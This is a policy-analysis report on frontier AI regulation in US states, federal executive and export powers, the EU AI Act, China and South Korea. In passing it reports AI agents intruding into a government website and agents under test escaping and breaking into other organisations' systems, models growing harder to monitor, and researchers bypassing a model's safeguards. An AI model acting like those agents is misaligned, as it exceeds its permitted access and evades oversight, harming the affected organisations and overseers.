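Because companies write their own frameworks, the laws can make it easier to penalize a company for breaking a specific promise than a vague one. For example, one company might promise not to release a model if an outside laboratory finds that it substantially helps a beginner make a known biological weapon, while another writes that it "may consider additional safeguards where appropriate". If both release models that fail the laboratory's test, the first has broken its framework and faces a lawsuit, but the second has probably done nothing unlawful, as long as it describes its test results honestly.

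The risk is realistic because the SaferAI study found this kind of wording in many companies' frameworks, and company lawyers now have a reason to add more.

Publicity, however, encourages stricter frameworks, because journalists, customers and competitors can compare them and a company may not want to have the weakest. New York's wording could also help, because the attorney general could argue that a page of generalities does not describe "in detail" how a company handles risk. No court has decided how much detail is enough, since the Act is not yet in force. DIGIT could settle some of this sooner by specifying what a framework must contain, if its rulemaking power extends that far. Bailey's phrase "starting point" fits the evidence, because the three laws will show what companies promise and, in Illinois, whether they keep their promises, but officials will need other powers to make the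 promises stricter.

### Sharing confidential reports between states

California, New York and Illinois exempt incident reports and internal-risk summaries from public-records requests. The public will see only yearly reports that combine and anonymize the information, due from 1 January 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Officials in the other 47 states may therefore know no more than the public about a model their residents use.

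Narayan proposes that New York pass the reports on through an existing platform for financial regulators, which could give states a secure channel without new legislation. New York is well placed to start because DIGIT is part of a financial regulator and the RAISE Act lets it send reports to "other governmental entities" at its discretion. California's and Illinois' laws are narrower, naming the governor, the legislature, the federal government and "appropriate state agencies", which most naturally means agencies of the same state.

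The proposal's weak point is that reports may not stay confidential after they leave New York. The RAISE Act exempts shared reports from disclosure under New York's public-records law, but it cannot change the records law of Ohio or Texas. Companies that expect leaks may write less detailed summaries. New York could reduce the risk by sharing reports only with states that promise equivalent protection, though this would exclude some states.

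### The federal attempt to pre-empt state laws

In June 2025 Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI regulation as part of a large budget bill (PYMNTS, 2025). The Senate removed the ban on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. In December President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Hochul signed the RAISE Act days later.

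The order does not cancel any state law. JD Supra's analysis explains that a challenge would need further agency action or a court case, and advises companies to treat the California and New York requirements as fully in effect. That advice was still sound in mid-November 2026, when California's law was in force and New York was registering companies. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says the federal government actively opposes state rules on frontier models, but that a consensus on published safety frameworks is emerging in the states and abroad, with bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

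Democrats won control of Congress in the November elections, according to a headline in ZDNet Korea. That makes a ban on state regulation with no federal rules in its place less likely, but Congress could still replace the state laws with a federal safety statute. The state laws provide for this. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. California and New York may accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of their own if it is at least as strict, and Illinois may accept federal compliance in place of compliance with its whole Act if the federal rules include equivalent audits.

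Pritzker argued at the signing that Congress and the president should pass similar legislation, according to the Springfield Business Journal. In the meantime, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national standard, because developers offer the same models across the country. California and Illinois both stop local governments from writing frontier AI rules.

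### Australia's plan

Australia's government announced in November 2026 that it would legislate for independent evaluation of frontier AI, mandatory incident reports and a new regulator, according to ZDNet Korea. The requirements would apply to frontier AI companies that want to do business in the country. The government has not yet settled the exact scope or starting date, so it is unclear whether "independent evaluation" means an audit of the company's compliance, as in Illinois, or tests of the model itself.

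The plan came after OpenAI told the Australian government in September that its AI agents had intruded into a government website. The government considered the information inadequate. Alongside the plan, it published a review calling for mandatory incident reports and better information-sharing. It said safety duties were needed to detect agents acting outside their instructions early and to respond quickly.

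If an AI agent breaks into a government website without hurting anyone or causing enormous damage, the American states require a report only if the incident meets their fourth category, which depends on deception and a materially higher catastrophic risk. Australia will have to define a reportable incident more broadly if it wants such cases reported. A rule covering any unauthorised access by a company's agents to someone else's computers would be easier to apply, but it would bring the regulator many more reports.

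## Government testing before release and export controls

The American state laws do not give officials the power to test a model before release. Federal agencies have staff who can run such tests, but no federal statute requires AI companies to allow them. Presidents and the Commerce Department have relied on older security laws, which give them broad powers over industry and trade and let them choose which products to cover. In less than three years they used these laws to make AI companies report their training plans, to control exports of model weights and, in June 2026, to send Anthropic a letter that led it to switch off two models worldwide.

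### Reporting under the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president direct industry towards military needs and lets the government demand information from companies. President Joe Biden used the power to demand information in Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, to require reports from anyone training or planning to train a "dual-use foundation model", roughly a very capable general model that could also do serious harm. Companies had to describe their training and how they protected it from theft, state who held the model weights, and hand over their safety test results.

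The interim threshold was 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for a model trained mainly on biological sequence data. ChinaTalk notes that the 10^26 figure later appeared in California's law and in China's draft export list.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly. Companies would have had to report any training run above 10^26 operations that was under way or planned within six months, and to answer the bureau's questions within 30 days. The bureau never finalised the rule. President Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

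This was only a notification duty, and it was easy to create and remove. Congress didn't vote on it in 2023, so it had no say when the duty ended, and a future president could bring it back under the same Act.

A second short-lived measure, the "AI diffusion" rule, extended export controls to the weights of some advanced models. The Commerce Department issued it in January 2025, a week before Biden left office. In May the new administration announced that it would rescind the rule because it "would have stifled American innovation", as quoted in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

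### Executive Order 14409

The administration changed course when models became good at breaking into computers. A commentary on the legal site Mondaq (2026) names Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as the catalyst, because they could find and exploit serious software flaws at scale. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gives the government 30 days with each model, down from 90 in an earlier plan.

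The text, published as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a process that works as follows:

1. The agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence service, decides which results make a model a "covered frontier model", after consulting other officials.
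3. A developer may ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies.
4. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run power grids.
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The 30 days come before the release to partners, although Breaking Defense (2026) and others describe them as coming before public release. If a developer hands over a model on 1 September, its partners could have it by 1 October, but the public might wait until December because the order doesn't limit how long partners can have exclusive access. Officials who help choose the partners may also influence how long that access lasts.

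Because the criteria are classified, a developer cannot calculate whether its model is covered, whereas it could with a compute threshold. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts these criteria with the EU's public ones. Secrecy prevents developers from training their models on the test questions, which they can do with the Chinese question banks. But it also prevents anyone outside government from checking whether the NSA treats two similar models alike.

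Breaking Defense argues that developers cannot opt out of the NSA's assessment, because the order directs officials to evaluate models' cyber abilities whether or not the companies cooperate. This is true of models already on sale, which the NSA can test like any other customer, but it needs the developer's help to test an unreleased model.

Section 3 of the order ends by stating that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The general provisions preserve any authority that other laws give a department and create no right that a company could enforce in court. The statement on licensing therefore limits the voluntary scheme but not the Commerce Department's export powers.

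The Congressional Research Service, which advises members of Congress, said the scheme could miss dangerous models if major developers declined to take part, the secret criteria were too narrow, or 30 days was too short to find the problem. The order also provides no new money. The standards agency NIST had earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to test their models before and after release, but these had similar gaps. They did not include all the leading developers or provide for publishing the results.

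### The Commerce directive to Anthropic

Ten days after the order, the government used compulsory powers against Anthropic, which had cooperated with it. In April, Anthropic had given an earlier Mythos model to a few dozen organisations, including the US government, but withheld it from the public. In June it publicly released Fable 5, which another Mondaq (2026) article describes as essentially Mythos with added safeguards. The article reports that Anthropic gave the government a preview first.

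Within days, an American company told senior officials that researchers had found a way around the safeguards. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) summarises press reports that the method gave access to the model's full ability to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter requiring Anthropic to get a licence before any export or transfer of its Mythos and Fable models. The requirement covered access by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

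According to Mondaq, Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. It could not separate foreign users from American ones in that time, so it disabled both models for all customers, as Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) also reports. American customers lost access too, although the letter restricted only foreigners.

Anthropic said that the vulnerabilities were minor and also present in other companies' models, but it didn't dispute that governments should be able to stop a release. EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) quotes the company's demand for "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

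On 26 June a second letter exempted "certain trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement, but only for Mythos 5. Anthropic said the approved group consisted of American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5, the public version, remained unavailable. On 30 June Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic began to restore access after 18 days. It had not gone to court, but had changed its privacy policy in the meantime to allow it to collect customers' citizenship and nationality.

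### Was the directive lawful?

Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that a particular transaction needs a licence. According to Just Security, such letters are fairly common for chips and chipmaking equipment going to China. They usually concern named buyers, and a public rule often follows. The letter to Anthropic named no buyers and covered all foreigners worldwide.

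The law firm Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The firm accepts that the models' reported abilities gave some factual basis for seeing such a risk, but it doubts that the two grounds support such a broad order.

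The Act controls "technology", which it defines as information necessary to develop, produce or use another item. The letter did not identify that item. A file of weights might qualify more easily, and the diffusion rule covered weights.

Foreign customers also never received the model, only its answers to questions they sent over the internet. In opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau had told companies that using software remotely is not an export if no underlying technology or source code is transferred. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters think the bureau lacks that power now.

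The rule on military intelligence covers particular countries, so it is hard to see how it could justify a licence requirement for a customer in Canada or Denmark.

One customer, the legal technology company Legion LegalTech, which has staff in Canada, sued in federal court to cancel the directive, arguing that it exceeded Commerce's authority. Commerce withdrew the requirement at the end of June, so the court may never need to decide the question. If it doesn't, the department would remain free to send another such letter, and the next company would face the same uncertainty.

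### Can the scheme stay voluntary?

The review under Executive Order 14409 is legally voluntary, so a developer can decline without breaking a rule or being fined. Commerce had its export powers before June 2026, and they don't depend on the order. Anthropic had already shown the government its model, so the directive wasn't a punishment for staying out of the scheme. It can be read as a response to a reported security hole, and officials withdrew the directive once they were satisfied.

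Both Mondaq articles give reasons to doubt that a company can treat the review as optional. According to one, it will become close to "de facto mandatory" because a company that stays out risks official scrutiny and damage to its reputation. According to the other, the threat of sudden export controls backs the voluntary scheme. Developers deciding whether to refuse now know that Commerce can take a product off the world market in an afternoon without having to publish its reasons.

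OpenAI's behaviour supports the sceptics. The Mondaq article on export controls cites reports that the administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. Mayer Brown describes an announcement on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, by an unnamed developer that is evidently OpenAI. The developer said it would release its new models first to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. It said the government had requested this, and called it a "short-term step" towards wider release. No published order required it. OpenAI may have wanted a cautious launch anyway, but the letter to its main competitor two weeks earlier very likely played a part.

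The scheme is therefore voluntary in name, but few companies will want to risk the consequences of refusing. Yet Anthropic's case weakens the incentive to cooperate, because giving officials a preview did not protect the company. If officials want developers to show them unfinished models, they need to offer something in return, such as an assurance that a reviewed model will not face a surprise ban unless new evidence appears.

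In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) calls for a middle option. Mayer Brown describes one that needs no new law. The Commerce Department could publish a control for models with specified technical features, using the existing holding category for new technologies in its regulations. Developers would then know in advance which abilities require a licence.

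Some also suspect that officials singled Anthropic out. The Department of War had designated the company a supply-chain risk in February after it tried to limit how the military used its models, and the two were still in litigation. Just Security notes the speculation without endorsing it, and suggests that Commerce could end it by explaining the threat, what a company must do to remove it, and whether other models pose the same threat. While the reasons for a letter are secret, outsiders can't tell whether it is a justified emergency measure or the result of a grudge.

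### The American AI Security Act

Rep. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, wants Congress to make the reviews compulsory. When Trump signed the June order, Gottheimer's office argued in *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026) that responsible companies would cooperate but that the government could not rely on every developer to do so. He announced the American AI Security Act on 18 September and introduced it on 10 November with Rep. Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The bill went to the House committees on Energy and Commerce and on Intelligence.

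The Commerce Department would write the detailed regulations. Before releasing a covered model or a substantially modified version of one, the developer would have to give the NSA access to it and information on its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The June order covers only the cyberattack abilities.

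The NSA would have 30 days to review a model, with one possible 30-day extension. The developer could generally release the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations. If the government missed its deadline, however, the developer could release it.

That last rule makes the bill different from both an ordinary licence and a Chinese filing. Developers would know the date by which they could launch, but an understaffed agency could let a dangerous model through by being slow. Gottheimer told a Washington audience on 17 November that outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, though his bill also depends on the NSA having enough capacity.

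Much would depend on what counts as a substantial modification. A developer that substantially updated its model six times a year would face at least six reviews, and up to 360 days of waiting if every review took the full time allowed and none overlapped. A narrow definition would spare developers that delay, but a series of small updates could then add up to a much more capable model without any review.

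### Other federal proposals

Most rival proposals focus on who may stop a dangerous model, and they disagree about whether that should be an agency or a court.

| Proposal | Who could stop a model | On what ground | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | The NSA, through recommendations that developers must generally follow before release | Cyber, chemical, biological or radiological danger | In two House committees since November 2026 |
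| FRONTIER Act | The Secretary of Commerce, by emergency order | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | In the House Energy and Commerce Committee; under revision |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Secretary of Homeland Security | The system has caused certain catastrophic incidents | Rep. Ted Lieu plans to push for it |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Congress itself, through a ban on release and a pause in advanced development | No federal agency yet exists to protect the public from AI risks | Introduced in both houses in September 2026 |
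| Senate negotiations | Undecided; companies could challenge a block in federal court | The government considers the model unsafe | Under discussion in September 2026 |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Imminent danger of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people | Reported in October 2026 |

Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, the AI Kill Switch Act and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that senators including the Republican leader, John Thune, Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were considering a "duty of care" for AI developers. The commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable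 steps to prevent harm and could send government auditors to test its products. Reuters could not establish what "reasonable" would mean. The same package would have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on some AI risks.

Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* reports that under Anthropic's draft, only Commerce could halt a model's development, deployment or internal use, and only through a judge. It is less clear whether this would rule out another export letter like the one in June. Such a letter formally requires a licence for foreign access and does not order a shutdown, though in June the practical result was the same. The clause would protect companies against arbitrary decisions, but if it covers export letters, it would also remove the only tool the government has so far used to stop a model quickly.

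None of this is close to becoming law. Eleven related bills cleared the House Science Committee in the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 lapses, so Gottheimer and Lawler would have to reintroduce theirs.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will have majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate in the new Congress. Trump suggested in September that he would not sign new rules for AI companies because existing powers were adequate. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, or 290 and 67 if everyone voted, so Democrats would need at least 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Lau and colleagues add that Rep. Lori Trahan may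 advance a revised FRONTIER Act without her Republican co-author, which would make those votes harder to find.

### China's export list

China has also applied a general trade power to AI models, much more publicly. On 16 October 2026 the ministries of commerce and of science and technology published the 40 proposed additions to the export catalogue as Announcement 48 and allowed about a month for comments. The catalogue dates from 2001 and in recent years has mainly covered technologies such as rare-earth processing, where the rest of the world depends on China. A State Council regulation already requires a licence to export anything listed as restricted, so the ministries can lawfully extend the requirement to AI by adding entries. The Cyberspace Administration has no such regulation to support its model filing.

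The additions are still a proposal until the ministries issue a final catalogue. The interim registration took effect on the day of the announcement, with no consultation. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with such a system. An exporter must register before it does any of the following with a listed technology:

- transfers ownership of it abroad, for example by selling the intellectual property;
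- licenses it to someone abroad;
- changes its owner or actual controller to a foreign entity;
- does anything else that the commerce ministry later specifies.

The rule also covers transfers that had begun but not finished by 16 October. The announcement requires exporters only to register, naming the recipient, the user and the purpose, so the process is closer to notification than to licensing.

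The rule on foreign control follows from the case of Manus, a Chinese maker of AI agents that had moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025, but a security review led by China's state planning agency later reversed the deal under the government's powers over foreign investment. Under the new catalogue, a similar sale would need an export licence even if the company had moved abroad first.

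The draft would require a licence to export the weights of frontier models and the main trade secrets behind them, including source code, architecture and methods for more efficient training. Other entries cover AI agents, chip design, training data, cyber capabilities, software that detects AI-generated content, and minority languages. ChinaTalk sees some entries as protecting intellectual property and others state security, although President Xi Jinping has described the two as connected.

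Open-weight models are the difficult case because a developer that posts its weights online has no buyer or contract. The registration form has a field for exports made without a contract, which may refer to open-sourcing, according to ChinaTalk. Developers have to judge for themselves whether they need to report a release.

The commerce ministry has said that the restrictions will not cover technology that is already public, which gives developers a reason to publish models before the new catalogue takes effect. A company that released the weights of a 2.2-trillion-parameter model before then might have to register the release but would not need a licence. If it waited, it would need one, and the ministry could refuse. The draft may therefore speed up the spread of some of the models it is meant to control. ChinaTalk expects this incentive to matter for models above the thresholds. In October,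 DeepSeek, Xiaomi, Meituan and Z.ai had no models with more than 2 trillion parameters, but their next releases could well exceed that.

Chinese companies have won users and trust abroad by giving away their model weights, at the expense of revenue. A licence requirement would hinder this strategy by letting officials decide, release by release, whether a leading developer may continue it.

The two governments also treat different things as an export. The American letter covered foreigners who only sent questions to a model on Anthropic's servers, while the Chinese draft focuses on the weights and know-how that let someone else run or copy a model. Commerce could therefore act after release, but Chinese officials dealing with open weights must decide before release.

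## Powers, penalties and the enforcement record

The American export letter of June 2026 led Anthropic to take two models offline for 18 days, without a fine, a hearing or a finding that the company had broken a rule. Enforcement under most AI laws is slower. Officials have to notice that a company has not filed, notified or published something, ask it to explain, and then order a correction or impose a penalty. By early December 2026, the European Commission had sent questions and Chinese officials had taken down thousands of AI products, though a missing filing was seldom clearly the reason for the takedowns.

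### Finding a provider that has not filed

Every public chatbot in China must display its filing number, which makes unfiled ones easy to spot, and some app stores check for a number too. Officials also make online platforms help find unfiled products. According to TechNode (2025), in spring 2025 the Shanghai office of the Cyberspace Administration directed companies including the large social platforms Xiaohongshu and Bilibili to remove unauthorised AI products, and both opened channels for reporting harmful AI content.

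Enforcement is harder in the European Union, because nobody can tell from using a chatbot how much compute its developer used to train it. The AI Office depends largely on companies to notify it, and on people who know when a company hasn't. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced a whistleblower tool for people who work with AI providers, and a separate channel for companies that build on a general-purpose model to report its provider. The public can also complain about AI systems that the Office supervises.

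A missing publication is much easier to detect than a missing notification. Every provider of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of its training content, so officials can look for it. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set of the Commission's first information requests went to companies that had neither published a summary nor joined informal talks with the AI Office.

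Incident reporting has a different weakness, because a fine for late reporting can't make a company report something it never noticed. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, told journalists in Lisbon that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported their incidents, but that the Commission had sometimes learned of cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). She added that companies are sometimes unaware of what their own agents are doing.

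### Requests for information

Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission demand the documentation that providers must keep, and any other information it needs to check compliance. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and mention the fines for wrong or misleading answers. The AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before sending a request.

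The Commission first used this power three weeks after it took effect. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the requests to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq gives 29 August. Mätzler is the more reliable source because his firm represents providers in their dealings with the AI Office. 29 August was a Saturday, and Virkkunen posted about the requests on LinkedIn that weekend.

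The requests were titled "Simple request for information", but they were binding. Mondaq explains that for certain AI systems, a company may ignore a "simple" request, although it can be fined for a false answer. Article 91 makes no such exception for general-purpose models. It requires the provider to supply the information, and a provider that fails to comply can be fined.

Accounts of the number of recipients also differ. A Commission spokesman said on 1 September that more than 30 companies had received requests, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). In October Virkkunen said that about ten companies with the most advanced models had to answer questions on safety, and about 20 had to answer questions on copyright and training data (TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*). Mondaq applies the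 figure of more than 30 to the copyright group alone, probably by mistake. The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies. The safety questions covered outside testing and how companies monitor a model after launch, and the Commission enclosed guidance on carrying out external evaluations.

On 6 November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents that summer in which agents under test at the two companies had broken into other organisations' systems. It asked how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices, and about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

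In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers.

The AI Act may not cover these incidents. Lawyers had already disputed the point in October, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Act exempts some research, and the agents escaped from tests, not from products that customers were using. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could instead treat the escapes as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Its case seems stronger if a company was testing a model it already sold or was about to sell than if it was testing a research model it never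 meant to release. If the Commission loses, a developer could run its most dangerous experiments without being subject to the Act's strictest duties.

China's Interim Measures give officials a similar power. Article 19 requires providers to explain, on request, the source, size and type of their training data, their labelling rules and how their algorithms work. Because providers submit a dossier before launch, officials start with far more information than the AI Office does.

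### Access to the model

When documents aren't enough, the European Commission can test a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to test it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out how. The Commission decides what access it needs, by what means and by when. It can ask for access to the source code, model weights and hosting infrastructure, at every level available to the provider's own employees. It can also require the provider to switch off logging so that the company can't see what officials test.

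Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks the Office's powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI. That is fair for access to models, since the test accounts in a Chinese filing dossier let officials question a model but not see its internal workings. It is less convincing for control over launches, because China, unlike the EU, makes providers wait for a filing number first.

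Before appointing an independent expert, the Commission must consider any contract the expert has had with the provider, or with any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months. The people with the most experience of testing frontier models are likely to have such contracts, because the Code of Practice tells signatories to hire outside evaluators. The rule does not bar them automatically, but the Commission may have to choose between experience and independence from the industry, or build up its own testers.

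### Orders to correct or withdraw

Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask a provider to meet its basic duties, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. The Commission can also ask for measures to reduce a systemic risk, but only after its own evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern". If a provider offers suitable commitments during a structured dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. It can fine a provider that ignores a requested measure.

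The implementing regulation lets the Commission act faster in urgent cases, where there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission can then order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. It needs only a *prima facie* finding, meaning that on first examination the provider appears to have broken the Act. This is the closest European equivalent to the American export letter, although Commerce did not have to find any breach.

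A provider could challenge the order's legal basis because Articles 91, 93 and 101 don't mention interim measures. Article 101 empowers the Commission to adopt "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for fines, but the provider would probably argue that stopping a product is more than a procedural arrangement. The Commission could answer that interim measures only make its existing powers effective in an emergency. A court would have to settle the dispute, which resembles the Chinese one about whether an agency can turn a filing into a licence.

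In China, Article 21 of the Interim Measures lets officials warn a provider, criticise it publicly or order it to correct a fault. If the provider refuses, or the case is serious, they can suspend the service. The article also refers officials to the penalties in higher laws, including the Cybersecurity Law, where those apply. The April 2023 draft included fines of up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), but the final text dropped them.

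The 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms still carry a fine for failing to file an algorithm. Officials first warn the company and order it to correct the failure. If it refuses or the case is serious, they suspend updates to the service and fine it between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan. Suspension is the more serious penalty, since the highest fine is a tenth of Shenzhen's maximum subsidy for a registered algorithm, which is 1 million yuan.

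### China's campaigns

Much of China's visible enforcement comes in campaigns. The Cyberspace Administration names a set of targets, and its local offices and the platforms act on them over a few months. The published results mix unfiled services with fake videos, cloned voices and missing labels.

| Campaign | Reported results | Did it target missing filings? |
|---|---|---|
| National, April to June 2025 (first phase) | More than 3,500 AI products handled, 960,000 items removed, nearly 3,700 accounts closed | Yes, among other faults |
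| Shanghai's part of it | About 2,700 AI agents taken down, 820,000 posts removed, 1,400 accounts penalised | Yes, one of six targets |
| Unlabelled AI content, February 2026 | 13,421 accounts penalised, 543,000 items removed | No |
| National, four months from 30 April 2026 | 5.6 million posts, 49,000 accounts and 2,400 apps removed or penalised | Yes, alongside harmful content |

The figure of 3,500 products comes from MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator cracks down on AI-technology misuse in new initiative* (2025), a summary of the regulator's statement, and covers small programs inside other apps and AI agents as well as full apps. If Shanghai counted the same way, its 2,700 agents were about three-quarters of the national total, so probably most of the products were small agents that people had set up on a platform and few were large models. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how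 many model developers had skipped a filing.

The February 2026 figures from TechNode (2026) cover penalties against accounts that posted AI-made stories or impersonated public figures without a label. None of these penalties was for a missing filing.

The campaign that began on 30 April 2026 dealt more directly with the filing system. Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026) reported that officials would examine the registration and safety review of large models, and remove disinformation and low-grade material that the regulator called "digital swill". The Cyberspace Administration announced the first results on 6 July. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration confirmed enforcement results of AI application investigation* lists Huawei, Alibaba, Zhipu and DeepSeek among the companies involved, though this does not show that they were at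 fault.

The totals for 2026 apparently refer to the same campaign. They deserve some caution because they come from a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, OECD's *China Cracks Down on Harmful AI-Generated Content* (2026). If they are right, officials acted against more apps than the 2,200 services and applications that had completed a filing or registration by the end of October. Many of the apps they acted against may have used AI only to produce banned material, or may have needed no filing.

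Removing products from shops and platforms takes little time, and it reaches developers whom officials can't find or who live abroad. Platforms do much of the enforcement, because the regulator orders them to inspect their users. But a platform that fears punishment has a reason to remove doubtful products as well as unlawful ones. The published totals don't show how often developers appealed or got an agent restored.

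The European Commission has also started to question app stores under a different law, the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms. On 2 December 2026, the day the EU's ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent took effect, it asked Google Play and Apple's App Store what they were doing to stop people downloading such apps (The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026)). The questions concern banned uses of AI, not whether a model's provider has notified anyone.

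### The Alien Chat prosecution

The most severe known penalty for running a Chinese chatbot was for its content. Two developers, whom the press calls Wang and Li, created a companion chatbot named Alien Chat in 2023. Police detained them in April 2024 after finding explicit material in the chatbot's chat histories. By then it had 116,000 registered users, 24,000 of them paying, according to The Star's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* (2026). A Shanghai court sentenced one to four years in prison and the other to 18 months for creating pornographic material for profit.

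Cao (2026) reported in *AI software under lens for facilitating porn talk* that Alien Chat was built on an overseas model. A product that calls an unfiled foreign model generally can't go through China's lighter registration, so the app presumably had no lawful route to the public in that form. Prosecutors nevertheless relied on an ordinary criminal offence, and they could have brought the same charge over a similar app that had all the required filing or registration numbers.

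The appeal depends partly on whether the developers "created" the messages, which they did not write themselves. A model generated them in private conversations, in response to what users typed. The answer probably depends on how far the developers steered the model towards such material, for instance through the instructions they gave it. According to a defence lawyer quoted in *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial* (Zhang, 2026), the Shanghai First Intermediate People's Court began to hear the appeal on 14 January 2026 and then adjourned it to wait for expert opinions.

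If the court upholds the sentences, developers will have a strong reason to monitor and filter private chats, which would reduce users' privacy. The threat of prison also affects the decisions of people who run small companies, because they can escape a fine by closing the company but would still face prison.

### South Korea's grace period

South Korea's science ministry has said it will not impose fines for at least the first year of the AI Basic Act, so the first fine can't come before late January 2027. Until then, the ministry investigates companies only in exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths or serious human rights violations, and otherwise gives advice.

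The highest fine after that is 30 million won, about $20,000. It applies to companies that fail to tell users in advance that they are dealing with certain kinds of AI, foreign companies that do not appoint a local representative where the Act requires one, and companies that disobey an order to stop or correct a violation. A company that neglects the Act's safety duty is fined only if it disobeys such an order.

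The grace period is a sensible way to introduce an unfamiliar law to small companies, which made up much of the audience for the ministry's guidance. It makes little difference to the developers of the largest models, because even the full fine would be negligible for them.

### What the fines are worth

The EU AI Act sets the highest fines of any law in this comparison. Under Article 101, the European Commission can fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must find that the provider intentionally or negligently broke the Act, withheld or falsified information, ignored a requested measure, or refused access to a model.

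The table applies several laws to one imaginary company with a yearly turnover of $20 billion. The last column shows how long the company would take to make sales equal to the fine.

| Law | Highest fine | Share of turnover | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | $600 million | 3% | 11 days |
| New York, later violations | $3 million | 0.015% | 79 minutes |
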